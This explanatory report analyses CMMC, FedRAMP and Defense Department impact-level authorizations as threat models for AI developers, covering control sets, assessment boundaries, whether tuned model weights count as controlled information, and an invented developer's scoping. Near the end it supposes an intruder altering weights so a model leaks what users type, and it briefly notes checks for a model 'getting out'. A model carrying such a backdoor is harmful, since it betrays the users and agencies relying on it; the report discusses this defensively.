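# CMMC, FedRAMP and Defense Department Cloud Authorization as Threat Models for AI Developers

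## Threat models, control sets and the three US authorization programs

AI developers that sell to the US government have to meet its security requirements and show that they do, mostly through three programs. The Defense Department uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether contractors protect the government information they hold. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses a cloud service once so that many agencies can use it. For cloud services that hold military data, the Defense Department also uses impact levels (IL), which grade how sensitive the data may be. IL5 covers sensitive unclassified data, and IL6 covers secret data. Since September 2025 the department has signed its documents as the Department of War.

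*FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported in early November that Perplexity had earned a full FedRAMP certification at Class C, the class closest to the old "moderate" grade. OpenAI's ChatGPT had a pilot certification at the same class, Google's Gemini for Government had one a class lower, and Anthropic had products among the nearly 100 that had begun the process.

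Suppose a developer announces that its model has an IL5 authorization. What has anyone shown about the company's security, and against whom?

An authorization is a government decision that an agency may put data of a stated sensitivity on a system. For the impact levels, this decision has two steps. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which writes the department's cloud rules, first grants a provisional authorization. A "mission owner", the military office that wants the service, can then use this initial approval to grant its own authority to operate, according to Defense Daily's *DISA Approves 23 Cloud Service Offerings*. An older set of DISA slides, *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, specifies that provisional authorizations are for cloud service offerings, not for their providers. The developer's offices and training clusters are relevant only where they connect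 to the offering.

FedRAMP has faced a similar misreading. In *What's Changing in 2026*, it complains that "far too many people" took a FedRAMP authorization for a blanket acceptance of risk across the federal government. In 2026 it replaced the term "authorization" with "certification". When it proposed the change, FedRAMP explained that an agency gets a package of security information about the service. An official at the agency still has to decide whether to use the service. The classes, which run from A to D, show how deep the information in the package goes, according to FedRAMP, and do not rank products by how secure they are.

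That much settles who decided what. Finding out which attackers the product can withstand takes a different tool.

### The four parts of a threat model

A threat model describes what someone wants to protect, which attackers they want to protect it from, what those attackers can do, and what routes they might use.

A foreign intelligence service might try to steal a model that a developer has finished training but not released. The asset is the file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, since whoever copies them has the model. The attacker can spend a year on the job, knows of software flaws that the software's makers have not found, and can pay or pressure an employee. It could break into the laptop of an engineer who works on the training cluster, and from there reach the storage that holds the weights. Security specialists call this an advanced persistent threat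 (APT), meaning a skilled, well-resourced attacker, usually a state, that is willing to pursue one target for a long time.

The same company can write a second threat model for a different asset, such as the prompts that an Army logistics office types into the hosted chatbot. Here the attacker is a criminal who uses a stolen password and off-the-shelf tools to get in through the login page. Requiring every user to log in with a hardware key addresses most of this threat, but it does almost nothing about an engineer on a foreign payroll, who already has a key. Whether the company counts as secure therefore depends on which threat model is used.

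### How a control set contains a threat model

A control set is a list of security requirements that an organization must meet and show that it meets. Many of these requirements don't mention an attacker, but they still depend on assumptions about one. For example, under AC-7, a control listed in the certification rules of FedRAMP (2026), a system should lock an account or delay the next logon attempt after a certain number of failures within a certain time. Whoever sets that limit has to assume something about how an attacker will get in. A limit of three or five tries makes sense against someone guessing passwords at the login page, but no limit helps against someone who has taken over the session of a user who already logged in.

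Who sets the number also matters. FedRAMP used to set most such values itself, but under the 2026 rules it has removed most of them and expects providers to set their own. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), the rulebook for clouds that hold military data, still has an appendix of values. Two services can therefore both meet AC-7 even though their owners had rather different attackers in mind.

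Whoever writes a control set chooses an asset, a harm and a strength of protection, even if they never write the choice down. The asset is usually the easiest of the three to identify. FedRAMP's new rules require a provider to report an incident that affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The accompanying severity scale, from N1 to N5, measures the effect on customers. The asset is therefore the customer's data, and the harm is harm to the customer. Read literally, this wording would not require a provider to report the theft of a developer's weights if the thief left all the customer data alone.

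CMMC protects two kinds of information, and their definitions do the same work. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, sets them out in full:

- Federal contract information (FCI) is non-public information that the government provides, or that someone generates for it, under a contract to develop or deliver a product or service. Simple transactional details, such as those needed for a payment, do not count.
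- Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is information that the government creates or possesses, or that someone else creates or possesses on its behalf, where a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard it.

The definition of CUI excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems if the information did not come from an executive agency and was not created or held for one. On that wording, a model that a company trained for its own commercial purposes appears to fall outside the definition, but a version that it trained for the Defense Department on the department's documents could well be CUI.

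The attackers are harder to identify, and readers often have to infer them from the requirements. DISA's guide sets minimum background investigations for the provider's staff, which suggests concern about disloyal employees. Its rules on legal jurisdiction and data location suggest concern about a foreign government with power over a data center. The separation requirements between impact levels suggest an intruder who gets into a less sensitive part of the cloud and tries to move to another. These are inferences, since most controls serve several purposes. A background check, for example, also catches people with ordinary debts and grudges. Elsewhere, the guide sorts vulnerabilities purely by consequence. Its worst category, CAT I, covers any flaw whose exploitation leads directly and immediately to a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity, regardless of who exploits it.

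A control set can reasonably leave out the attacker. Good account management and prompt patching hinder both criminals and states, so thousands of companies can reuse the same list of requirements, and assessors can check it the same way each time. FedRAMP depends on that reuse. The drawback is that the finished certificate shows that the provider met the requirements but not how capable an attacker would need to be to get past them.

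### How the NIST documents fit together

Most of these requirements come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's civilian standards agency. Its documents follow a fairly simple order, starting with how much harm a loss would do and ending with what an organization must do about it.

FIPS 199 comes first. Under this standard an agency considers what would happen if its information lost confidentiality (the wrong person reads it), integrity (someone alters it) or availability (nobody can get at it). It grades each loss low, moderate or high, for a limited, a serious, or a severe or catastrophic effect on the agency's operations, its assets or individuals. For a chatbot that helps officials draft procurement papers, the result might be:

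{(confidentiality, moderate), (integrity, moderate), (availability, low)}

A companion standard, FIPS 200, sets the level of the whole system at the highest of the three, so this system is moderate. The level doesn't depend on how likely an attack is or who the attacker is. Two agencies that would suffer equally from a leak get the same level, even if a foreign service has spent years trying to get into one and nobody has tried to get into the other.

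The level then determines which controls apply from SP 800-53, NIST's catalog for federal systems, which includes AC-7. NIST defines low, moderate and high baselines from the catalog, each a starting list of controls for systems at that level. FedRAMP's older track builds on these baselines. Military systems use the same catalog through a separate instruction, CNSSI 1253, issued by the committee that sets rules for national security systems. DISA requires cloud providers to follow that instruction.

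A contractor's own network is not a federal system, so SP 800-53 would be a poor fit for it. NIST therefore derived SP 800-171 from that catalog for companies that hold CUI. NIST started with the moderate baseline, removed the controls that only a federal agency would carry out, and kept those that bear on confidentiality. Revision 2, the edition that CMMC uses, has 110 requirements. They mainly protect against someone reading the government's information, and less against an attacker who wants to corrupt a contractor's data or knock its service offline.

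SP 800-172 adds 35 enhanced requirements for CUI that belongs to critical programs or high value assets. According to GAO, NIST designed these requirements to respond to a particular kind of attacker, the advanced persistent threat (APT). The Defense Department chose 24 of the 35 for CMMC's top level, which it meant for select contracts.

This arrangement is somewhat at odds with the reasons for having CMMC. GAO's report opens with some 200,000 defense companies that face growing APT activity, and it cites a 2025 intelligence assessment that found states were targeting such companies for sensitive information. Yet the requirements NIST wrote to counter APTs apply to only a small share of these companies. Cost is a likely reason, since small businesses make up about three-quarters of the defense industrial base and had already objected to the price of simpler assessments. The 110 requirements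 still have some value against states, which also use stolen passwords and unpatched servers when those are enough. But meeting all 110 shows only that a company can protect CUI to the general standard, not that it could keep out a determined intelligence service.

### The three programs compared

CMMC adds few requirements of its own. The government has required the 15 basic safeguards for FCI since 2016, and the Defense Department already required the 110 for CUI, but nobody checked that contractors met them. In 2019 the department's Inspector General found that contractors did not consistently implement the requirements they had agreed to, and the department created CMMC in response. At the lowest of its three levels, the company assesses itself. At the middle level, either the company assesses itself or, for defense-related CUI, an accredited private firm called a C3PAO does. At the top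 level, the department's own assessors, the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC), do the assessment. The company receives a status that it needs to win a contract, so CMMC is not strictly an authorization, though people commonly group it with the two cloud programs.

FedRAMP runs two tracks. The older one, Rev5, uses control lists from SP 800-53. The newer one, 20x, uses Key Security Indicators, which measure outcomes. Providers of Class C and D services must verify these indicators continually by automated means. In both tracks, a private firm that FedRAMP calls an independent assessor (formerly a 3PAO) examines the service, except at the entry-level Class A, where a recent report under another security framework can replace the assessment.

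The impact levels build on FedRAMP. They are numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6 because DISA dropped the first and third levels of an earlier six-level scheme, according to FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*.

| Program | Whose data | Source of the controls | Who assesses | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMC | The government's FCI and CUI in the hands of defense contractors | Level 1: 15 requirements in a federal contract clause. Level 2: SP 800-171. Level 3: SP 800-171 and 24 requirements from SP 800-172 | The company, a C3PAO or DIBCAC, depending on level and data | The program office picks the level for each contract; the C3PAO or DIBCAC grants the status, or the company affirms its own |
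| FedRAMP | Federal agencies' data on commercial cloud services | Rev5: SP 800-53. 20x: Key Security Indicators | An independent assessor (optional at Class A) | FedRAMP certifies the service; an official at each agency authorizes its use |
| Impact levels | Defense Department data, from public (IL2) to secret (IL6) | SP 800-53 through FedRAMP, with DISA's additions | A third-party assessor or the department | DISA grants the provisional authorization; the mission owner's authorizing official grants authority to operate |

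As of December 2026, CMMC can require only self-assessments, because the Defense Department suspended the next phase in July. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the department's reform task force has since outlined short- and medium-term steps. FedRAMP is replacing Rev5 with 20x and will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on June 11, 2027. By early November, 20x had produced no certification at Class D, the successor to the old "high" grade. FedRAMP (2026) published proposed requirements for a Class D pilot only in October. DISA's program continues, and Okta (2026), which sells identity software, announced an IL5 provisional authorization in July. Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026), a vendor's guide, dates the current rulebook to December 2025.

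## Finding out which authorization an AI developer needs

An AI developer can work out which program applies by asking what kind of agreement it is signing, whose data it will hold, and who will run the computers, in that order. The agreement comes first because it determines which rules can apply. A company that starts by hiring an assessor may pay for an assessment that none of its customers needed.

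### What kind of agreement it signs

32 CFR Part 170, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (eCFR, 2024), covers companies that win a Defense Department contract or subcontract and will process, store or transmit FCI or CUI on their own unclassified systems to perform it. Very small purchases are exempt. Senior acquisition officials can also waive CMMC for a particular purchase, but the contractor's other security duties remain.

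The department's purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), make the regulation part of the contract. Under DFARS subpart 204.75, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification*, the contracting officer adds clause 252.204-7021 and may not award the contract to a company that lacks a current CMMC status at the required level. Until November 9, 2028, the officer includes the clause only if the program office decides that the contractor needs a specific level, so a developer has to read the solicitation to know whether CMMC applies. After that date, the officer includes it whenever the contractor has to handle FCI or CUI on its own systems.

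The July 2026 suspension complicates that reading. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, contracting officers must remove requirements for outside assessments from open solicitations "as soon as practicable", but have until the next option or scheduled administrative change to remove them from existing contracts. An existing contract may therefore still contain a requirement that the department has ordered removed. The suspension doesn't affect an older clause, 252.204-7012, which requires contractors that hold CUI to meet SP 800-171. A company that falls short risks penalties under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

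An exemption for commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) items might cover most AI products. The general federal purchasing rules define a COTS item as a commercial product that a company sells in substantial quantities on the open market and offers to the government unmodified. Under DFARS 212.371, *Inapplicability of certain provisions and clauses to contracts*, the CMMC clause, clause 7012 and the 15 basic safeguards for FCI either don't apply to COTS purchases or apply only in modified form.

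But the same section classifies COTS items as a subset of commercial *products*. Access to a model on the developer's own servers looks more like a commercial *service*, which the CMMC clause expressly covers. A developer could answer that it licenses the same software to everyone and that hosting is just the delivery method. That argument is stronger for a standard model installed on the customer's own machines. It gets much weaker if the developer tunes the model for the Army or adds engineering support, because the exemption covers only contracts that are solely for COTS items.

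Congress allows the department to use other transaction agreements for research and prototypes outside the ordinary procurement rules, so the parties negotiate most of the terms. Subpart 204.75 prescribes the CMMC clause for solicitations, contracts, task orders and delivery orders, and does not list other transactions. In PubKGroup's *Cyber and Other Transaction Agreements*, an undated item that appears to predate the current regulation, the department's Katie Arrington said that these agreements would be subject to CMMC. The better reading of the current text is that CMMC does not apply to them automatically, but that the department can write the same duties into any agreement.

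In June and July 2025, the Defense Department made awards worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In its contract notice, the department described OpenAI's award as a fixed-amount prototype other transaction agreement and committed just under $2 million at the start. Anthropic described its own award as a two-year prototype other transaction agreement.

The CMMC clause probably did not bind OpenAI or Anthropic through these agreements when they signed. The agreements had the wrong legal form, and the clause took effect only in November 2025, after they were signed. Even for ordinary contracts signed before that date, the department needs the contractor's consent to add CMMC, according to the preamble to the Department of Defense's final rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). The same is probably true of Google and xAI if their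 awards took the same form. The public notices leave out the security terms, so the companies may have negotiated similar duties. If a prototype leads to an ordinary production contract, the department can include the clause in that contract.

### Whose data it will hold

A developer's own training data, source code and commercial model do not bring it under CMMC, but even a small amount of FCI can. A non-public statement of work in a sales engineer's mailbox is probably enough, even if the Army never enters any data into the product.

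CUI is harder to recognize. Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2*, a law firm's guide, notes that the government generally marks CUI or identifies it in the contract, and advises companies to also look for information they have derived from it. For an AI developer, that could include logged prompts, test sets, and the outputs of a model that has processed CUI. The marks are not fully reliable. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) lists inconsistent marking among the complaints in more than 1,100 responses to the department's review. An unsure developer should ask the contracting officer in writing before letting the data into its systems.

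Pursuing the wrong authorization can be expensive. For a company that is not a small business, Greenberg Traurig gives the estimated cost of a Level 2 assessment, the kind that covers CUI, as $40,691 every three years if the company assesses itself and $109,632 if a private assessor does it. The outside assessment is estimated at $100,293 for a small business. The Small Business Administration estimates that certification can cost a small firm much more, about $593,800, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), another law firm. Part of the gap may come from what each figure includes, since the department leaves out the cost of putting the safeguards in place, reasoning that contractors were already required to have them.

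The duties also apply to subcontractors, so a small subcontract can bring a developer under CMMC when a $200 million prototype agreement does not. Section 170.23 of the regulation, which CustomsMobile's *Application to subcontractors* reprints, covers subcontractors at every tier that will handle FCI or CUI on their own systems. Suppose a defense integrator builds a maintenance assistant for the Navy on a developer's model. If the integrator runs the model itself and shares no government information, the developer takes on no CMMC duties from the work. If the integrator sends the developer's engineers ship drawings marked as CUI so they can tune the model, the developer becomes a subcontractor handling CUI and needs its own CMMC status.

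Subpart 204.75 limits CMMC to unclassified contractor systems. A developer's classified work falls under the National Industrial Security Program, which has its own rules for facilities and cleared staff.

### Who runs the computers

Part 170 does not apply to federal information systems that a contractor operates on the government's behalf. If the department itself buys a hosted model as a cloud service, DFARS 252.239-7010 requires the provider to follow DISA's cloud rules, and the service needs an authorization at the right impact level. That authorization covers only the cloud service, so the developer may still need a CMMC status for the office systems where its staff keep contract documents.

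A developer can also be another contractor's cloud supplier, which is probably the easiest case to overlook. For example, an aircraft-parts maker may want to send some of its CUI to a hosted model. Clause 7012 allows this only if the cloud provider meets the FedRAMP Moderate baseline or equivalent requirements. The parts maker must "require and ensure" that its supplier complies, according to the clause as quoted by Schellman, an assessment firm, so the developer encounters the requirement as a condition of the sale. The developer does not need a CMMC status for the hosted service, and the parts maker's assessment still covers its own equipment that connects to the service.

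The details depend on what the developer does for its customer:

- A hosted model that handles CUI is a cloud service, so the FedRAMP test applies.
- If the developer's engineers process CUI by hand on ordinary company systems, that work is not a cloud service. It falls inside the customer's own assessment, against all the Level 2 requirements.
- If the model only reads security logs, for example to sort alerts, it holds no CUI, but the assessment covers it anyway. Part 170 treats such logs as security protection data and the service as a security protection asset.
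- If the service touches neither CUI nor security data, it does not count as an external service provider under the program.

A provider without a FedRAMP authorization can try to show that its service is equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate, on terms the department set in a December 2023 memo. A FedRAMP-recognized assessor has to examine the service against the whole moderate baseline, and the provider has to give its customer the evidence. PreVeil, which sells encrypted email and file storage to defense contractors and so has an interest in these rules, objects that the memo permits no open remediation items, although FedRAMP itself does. In that respect, equivalence is harder to achieve than authorization. Equivalence requires no decision from FedRAMP or a federal agency, but it also gives the provider no listing that other agencies can reuse, and each contractor has to decide for itself whether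 the evidence is good enough.

As of June 2026, the eCFR text of Part 170 still required a service to be "FedRAMP Authorized" at the moderate baseline or higher, but since its 2026 changes FedRAMP has issued certifications in classes. Class C is the natural match for that requirement, but the regulation does not equate the two. A developer with a new Class C certification should ask the department whether it qualifies before promising defense contractors that they can send it CUI.

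### Three routes into government use

Once a developer knows that its hosted model needs a cloud authorization, it still has a choice about how to get there.

**Inheritance through an authorized cloud.** The quickest route is usually to offer the model through a cloud company that already has an authorization. In August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no FedRAMP authorization of their own and still depended partly on providers such as Microsoft and Amazon, according to FedScoop's *The government wants to fast-track security reviews for AI companies*. Gordon Bitko of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, recommended this approach to model developers. He said in FedScoop's *Could a FedRAMP rehaul usher in the US government's AI age?* that FedRAMP has "hundreds and hundreds of controls" and that somebody has to be responsible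 for them.

This arrangement gives the developer less control. The cloud company deals with the customer and decides when to submit a new model for review. Oracle's Peter Guerra described new AI services going on sale to businesses while the government versions waited in the FedRAMP queue. The developer also has to place a copy of its weights on someone else's machines. In return, the assessor examines the cloud company's service and very little of the developer's own company, leaving out its offices and training clusters.

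A developer with its own authorization sells its service directly and decides what to release, though major changes may need review. In spring 2025 FedScoop reported that authorization cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, sometimes millions, and Bitko said that finding an interested agency could take months or even years. Officials at USAID, the foreign aid agency, had talked among themselves about sponsoring a review for OpenAI before the government effectively closed the agency. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic complained that submissions disappeared into an "unknown black box". These accounts describe the older track. The newer 20x track does not require an agency sponsor, which removes one of the longest waits, and several AI products have since obtained certifications.

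A single agency can also grant a narrower authorization that covers only its own use of the product. In 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, was working on one for ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI said that GSA was open to sharing the paperwork with other agencies. Each agency would still make its own decision.

This route subjects more of the developer to assessment than inheritance does. The assessment covers the service, the people who administer it, and the tools that deliver updates to it. A developer that builds on an authorized cloud can still inherit the controls for buildings and hardware, leaving it responsible for the layers it runs itself. The assessment excludes the training cluster unless the cluster connects to the service.

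**A separate government environment.** The developer or its customer can instead set up a copy of the product that only government users can reach. For example, OpenAI designed ChatGPT Gov so that agencies could run it in their own Microsoft cloud. If the agency runs the copy, the agency also authorizes it. The developer mainly supplies the software and updates, may see little of how people use the model, and has less say over when they move to a new version. If the developer runs the copy, it keeps that control but has to maintain a second product, with duplicate hardware and staff who can pass the required background checks. The time and cost depend mostly on how much it has to duplicate.

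The assessment can cover only the separate environment, its administrators and the connections that carry updates into it. This helps a company that wants few outsiders examining its main business, but the authorization then shows little about how the company protects the original copy of its weights.

Developers can combine these routes. In 2025, Anthropic offered agencies government Claude accounts directly for $1, and agencies that wanted to connect their own software to the model could do so through Google's or Amazon's cloud.

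| The developer's situation | What it needs | What comes under assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Defense contract, with only FCI on its own systems | CMMC Level 1 self-assessment, if the contract requires it | The systems that handle FCI |
| Defense contract or subcontract, with CUI on its own systems | SP 800-171 under clause 7012, and a Level 2 self-assessment if the contract requires it | The systems that handle CUI, and those that protect them |
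| Sale solely of COTS items | No CMMC status | Nothing under CMMC |
| Prototype other transaction agreement | Whatever security terms the parties negotiate | Whatever those terms cover |
| Hosted model that receives a defense contractor's CUI | FedRAMP Moderate or its equivalent | The hosted service |
| Hosted model that a civilian agency buys directly | FedRAMP certification, or one agency's own review, and that agency's authorization | The hosted service and the staff and tools that run it |
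| Hosted model that a defense office buys directly | Authorization at the impact level that fits the data | The hosted service and the staff and tools that run it |
| Model that an authorized cloud company or an agency runs | The operator's authorization, extended to the model | Mainly the operator's environment |

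## Deciding which systems are inside the assessment

Once a developer knows which program applies, it has to draw the assessment boundary, which defines which systems, people and sites the assessment covers. The requirements apply only inside this boundary, so a company can meet all of them and still keep its most valuable file on a server that no assessor has examined.

### How CMMC sorts a contractor's systems

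Under CMMC, the company specifies the boundary before the assessment starts. For Level 2, Part 170 as published on eCFR sorts its assets into five categories according to what they have to do with CUI. Suppose a developer is tuning a model on Navy maintenance manuals that contain CUI:

- CUI assets process, store or transmit CUI. The server that runs the tuning is one, and the assessor checks it against all the Level 2 requirements.
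- Security protection assets protect the systems inside the boundary. The login system for the tuning server is an example. The assessor checks only the requirements that are relevant to the protection it provides.
- Contractor risk managed assets could handle CUI, but the company's policies and procedures are meant to keep CUI off them. An engineer's ordinary laptop on the same network might qualify. The company describes these assets in its system security plan, the document that explains how it meets the requirements. If the description is good enough, the assessor stops there.
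- Specialized assets can handle CUI, but the company cannot fully secure them. Examples include test equipment, industrial control systems and hardware that the government has lent to the company. The assessor only reviews what the plan says about them.
- Out-of-scope assets cannot handle CUI, do not protect anything that does, and are physically or logically separated from the CUI assets. The company has to be ready to justify this, but the assessor does not assess them.

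Contractor risk managed assets are the easiest category to apply too broadly, because a written policy can be enough to exempt a machine from a full assessment. An assessor who has doubts can make a limited check, but it must not materially increase the assessment's length or cost. When the department introduced this category and the one for specialized assets, Crowell & Moring's *CMMC 2.0 Scoping Guidance Limits the Scope of Cybersecurity Assessments* (2021) pointed out that both could shrink assessments.

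The department is stricter at Level 3. Its scoping guide, from the office of the DoD chief information officer, treats contractor risk managed assets as CUI assets at that level. Specialized assets also get a real assessment, although the company may put another device in front of them to supply the protection they lack. Level 1 is looser than Levels 2 and 3. It covers only systems that handle FCI, leaves out specialized assets, and requires no paperwork for anything outside the boundary.

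Part 170 also excludes a laptop used to reach a virtual desktop, provided it only passes along keystrokes, mouse movements and a picture of the screen, and its settings prevent any other handling of CUI. This saves a lot of money, since engineers can keep their usual laptops. But malware on such a laptop could still record the screen and the keystrokes, so the exclusion makes more sense as a rule about where data is stored than about how a spy might read it.

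TrustedSec, a consultancy that helps contractors with CMMC, finds the regulation and the scoping guides occasionally self-contradictory. A developer would benefit from writing down its reasoning for each borderline system before an assessor asks.

### FedRAMP's single test

FedRAMP uses one test instead of categories. Its *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to include every information resource likely to handle federal customer data or affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The rule already applies to new 20x certifications. It becomes mandatory for new Rev5 certifications on January 1, 2027, and services that are already certified can wait until their first independent assessment after that date.

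The scope of the assessment depends heavily on definitions that FedRAMP (2026) publishes separately. An information resource can be a server, a program, a policy or an employee. Handling data means doing anything with it, including viewing or deleting it. "Likely" means "a reasonable degree of probability based on context", which leaves plenty of room for disagreement. Federal customer data is whatever an agency or its users upload, store or otherwise supply to the service. For a chatbot, this clearly covers prompts and attached files. The definition excludes account details, telemetry and usage statistics, though an agency's contract can require the provider to protect those too.

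The test also covers anything likely to affect the data, so the boundary can include systems that never hold any. A deployment tool that never handles prompts probably belongs inside if someone could use it to install altered software on the government service. If the tool belongs to another company, the provider has to document how and why it uses the tool and how it reduces the risk. FedRAMP does not cover software that an agency installs and manages on its own machines.

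The provider decides which systems are inside the assessment and records the decision in its certification package. FedRAMP wants boundaries narrow enough to avoid unnecessary review of components that do not affect the service's security. Its 2025 proposal, *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard*, stated more bluntly that resources that fail both parts of the test should stay out of the assessment. A developer that leaves out its research systems is therefore following the rules as intended, provided that those systems can't affect the agency's data.

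### Separation at IL5

At IL5, the boundary also affects which hardware the developer can use. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) allows only clouds reserved for the Defense Department or the federal government. Federal customers can share machines if software keeps them apart, but all other customers, including state and local governments, must be on physically separate hardware. A developer therefore cannot host a state police force on the same servers as an Army office. At IL4, strong virtual separation between customers is enough.

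Providers used to be able to do this at a smaller scale by isolating IL5 work on its own computing and storage hardware inside a service authorized at IL4. InfusionPoints (2024), an advisory firm, found that the guide no longer listed this arrangement as acceptable.

Work on a Defense Department version of ChatGPT that could handle CUI began in February 2026, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). A defense official told Nextgov that the department had to build it in an environment separate from the commercial model. A former official said that in such projects, DISA builds the environment, while the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers might get in or the model might get out.

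It is less clear how far the separation extends to the tools and people that run the service. DISA counts the systems and networks that a provider uses to manage its hardware as part of the infrastructure, which suggests that they should be separate too. But the guide lists a link to the company's own network as something to review before granting an IL4 or IL5 authorization, rather than flatly forbidding it, and gives no specifics. The requirement is clearer at IL6, where the service must be a closed environment that includes its own management systems. The guide also draws a boundary around the provider's whole organization, including its corporate network, because the service inherits controls and leftover risk from it, but the authorization covers only the service.

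DISA has since tightened its rules for personnel. In the release dated June 30, 2026, it counts all provider personnel with access to the information systems as administrators, according to InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026). All of them need a Tier 3 background investigation, the level the government uses for Secret clearances. InfusionPoints sells reviews against the new rules, which gives it some incentive to read them broadly, and it concedes that providers still have to interpret "access". Even so, a support engineer who only reads error logs now has good reason to ask whether the rule applies.

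### Whether model weights count as CUI

Part 170 defines an asset as an item of value to stakeholders, and its examples include software, intellectual property and reputation. A developer's model weights meet that definition. But the five categories sort assets only by their connection to CUI, so weights that are not CUI get no protection of their own.

Information counts as CUI only if it has a connection to the government and a law, regulation or policy lets agencies safeguard it. Weights that a developer trained for its own commercial purposes fail the first condition because a company's own information is excluded. This is true regardless of the weights' value or the harm a thief could do with them, so even a frontier model that a foreign intelligence service might spend years trying to steal would not be CUI if it was trained for those purposes. Newer laws that name weights for protection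 might help satisfy the second condition, but they would not supply the connection to the government.

Government use alone does not change this. When an Army officer types CUI into a hosted model, the server holds CUI in its memory and perhaps in its logs, but the weights do not change. The server's protection covers the copy of the weights stored there, but not the original in the developer's own storage.

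If the developer gives an agency a copy, the government possesses the information, and that copy could be CUI if, for example, trade secret law requires officials to protect it. The developer's original would still fall under the exclusion, so two identical files could have different legal statuses depending on who holds them.

The strongest case for calling weights CUI comes from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of material. This adds a change to each of the original numbers:

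W(tuned) = W(base) + ΔW

In the Navy example, ΔW comes from the Navy's manuals, and the developer made the tuned model for the Navy, so it passes the first test. Whether it passes the second depends on what ΔW contains. Language models can memorize passages of their training material, and a model that can reproduce a restricted manual is storing it in some form. If the manuals were public, the tuned weights probably would not be CUI, but they could still be FCI because the developer produced them under a Navy contract.

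The hard case is a model that was trained on restricted manuals but does not seem to repeat them. The definition includes no technical test for this, and the developer cannot easily prove that no prompt would make the model reproduce a passage. Precision Federal, a vendor, advises treating tuned weights and prompt logs as CUI when they carry CUI content. This advice is not law, but it is probably the right default, because protecting one tuned model from the start takes much less work than tracking down its copies later.

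Engineers can limit the problem by storing ΔW in a separate, usually much smaller file called an adapter. Then only the adapter and any system that loads it need CUI protection. If they merge the adapter with the base weights, the whole merged file needs that protection, even though the almost identical base model may be kept in ordinary company storage.

Ownership of tuned weights concerns the right to use them, not the duty to protect them. The National Law Review warns that the government may assert that tuned weights were "developed under contract" even if the base model was entirely commercial, and finds no clear regulatory answer. But a developer that accepts the government's position on ownership would find it harder to argue that it did not create the weights for the government.

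Government information can also reach the commercial model by mistake. DISA forbids cloud providers from using the department's data for purposes not specified in the contract, so a developer cannot train its next commercial model on military prompts unless the contract allows it. If CUI entered a training run anyway, the training cluster would have processed it, and the question about ΔW would apply to a model that the company sells to the public.

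FedRAMP's terms produce a similar split. A developer's commercial weights are not federal customer data, because the agency does not supply them. The answer is less certain for weights that a developer tunes for an agency. The change log of FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2025) shows that "federal information" became "federal customer data" in October 2025, supposedly with no substantive effect. But under the government's general information policy, federal information includes information that others create for the government, while the newer term covers what the agency supplies. Tuned weights fit the old wording better, so the developer and the agency should settle their status in the contract.

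### One developer under all three programs

Halyard is an invented AI developer with 900 employees. It trains models on a cluster in a leased data center, keeps the finished weights in a weight store, and runs the models for paying customers through a commercial inference service. It runs a second copy of that service, the government service, in an authorized government cloud, and wants FedRAMP certification and an IL5 authorization for it. Under a Navy contract that requires CMMC Level 2, six Halyard engineers tune a model on manuals containing CUI. All employees use company laptops, one code repository and one identity system, which checks who they are and what they may open.

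Halyard first plans to run the Navy work on its training cluster, because that is where the chips are. This would make the cluster a CUI asset, subject to all 110 requirements. The cluster is hard to patch without interrupting training, but it is an ordinary computing system, unlike any of the examples of specialized assets. Hundreds of researchers also run experimental code on it every day. Making it meet the requirements would be expensive and would slow down everyone's work.

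So Halyard rents a few servers in a cloud that meets the FedRAMP Moderate baseline and sets them up as an enclave, a small separate environment for the Navy work. It copies the base weights in through a controlled transfer and sends the tuned weights to the Navy without returning them to the weight store. The six engineers work through virtual desktops, so their laptops stay out of scope. The table shows a reasonable result, though an assessor could disagree with several entries.

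| Halyard's system | CMMC Level 2, for the Navy contract | FedRAMP, for the government service | IL5, for the government service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Out, if all the tuning happens in the enclave | Usually out | Usually out |
| Weight store | Out, if tuned weights never return to it | Partly in: the copy that the service runs and the path it arrives by | Partly in, as under FedRAMP |
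| Commercial inference service | Out | Out, if nothing in it can affect agency data | Out, and on physically separate hardware |
| Government service | Out, if the Navy manuals stay off it | In | In |
| Staff laptops | Out for the six engineers; others are contractor risk managed assets if they can reach the enclave | Partly in: those that administer the service | Partly in: those that people use to reach the service |
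| Code repository | Partly in, depending on what it sends to the enclave | Partly in: the code and build tools for the service | Partly in, as under FedRAMP |
| Identity system | In, if the enclave relies on it | In, if administrators log in through it | In, if administrators log in through it; DISA also reviews its link to the corporate network |

The weight store is the hardest entry to judge under FedRAMP. A thief who copies the original weights doesn't affect any agency's data. An intruder who alters them before release might, for example by training the model to leak what users type. Halyard has to decide whether this is "likely" enough to put the whole store inside the boundary. It could instead record a digital fingerprint of each approved model and have the government service check it before loading the model. That protects against tampering after approval, but not before it. Either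 way, Halyard has much more reason under this test to protect its weights from alteration than from theft.

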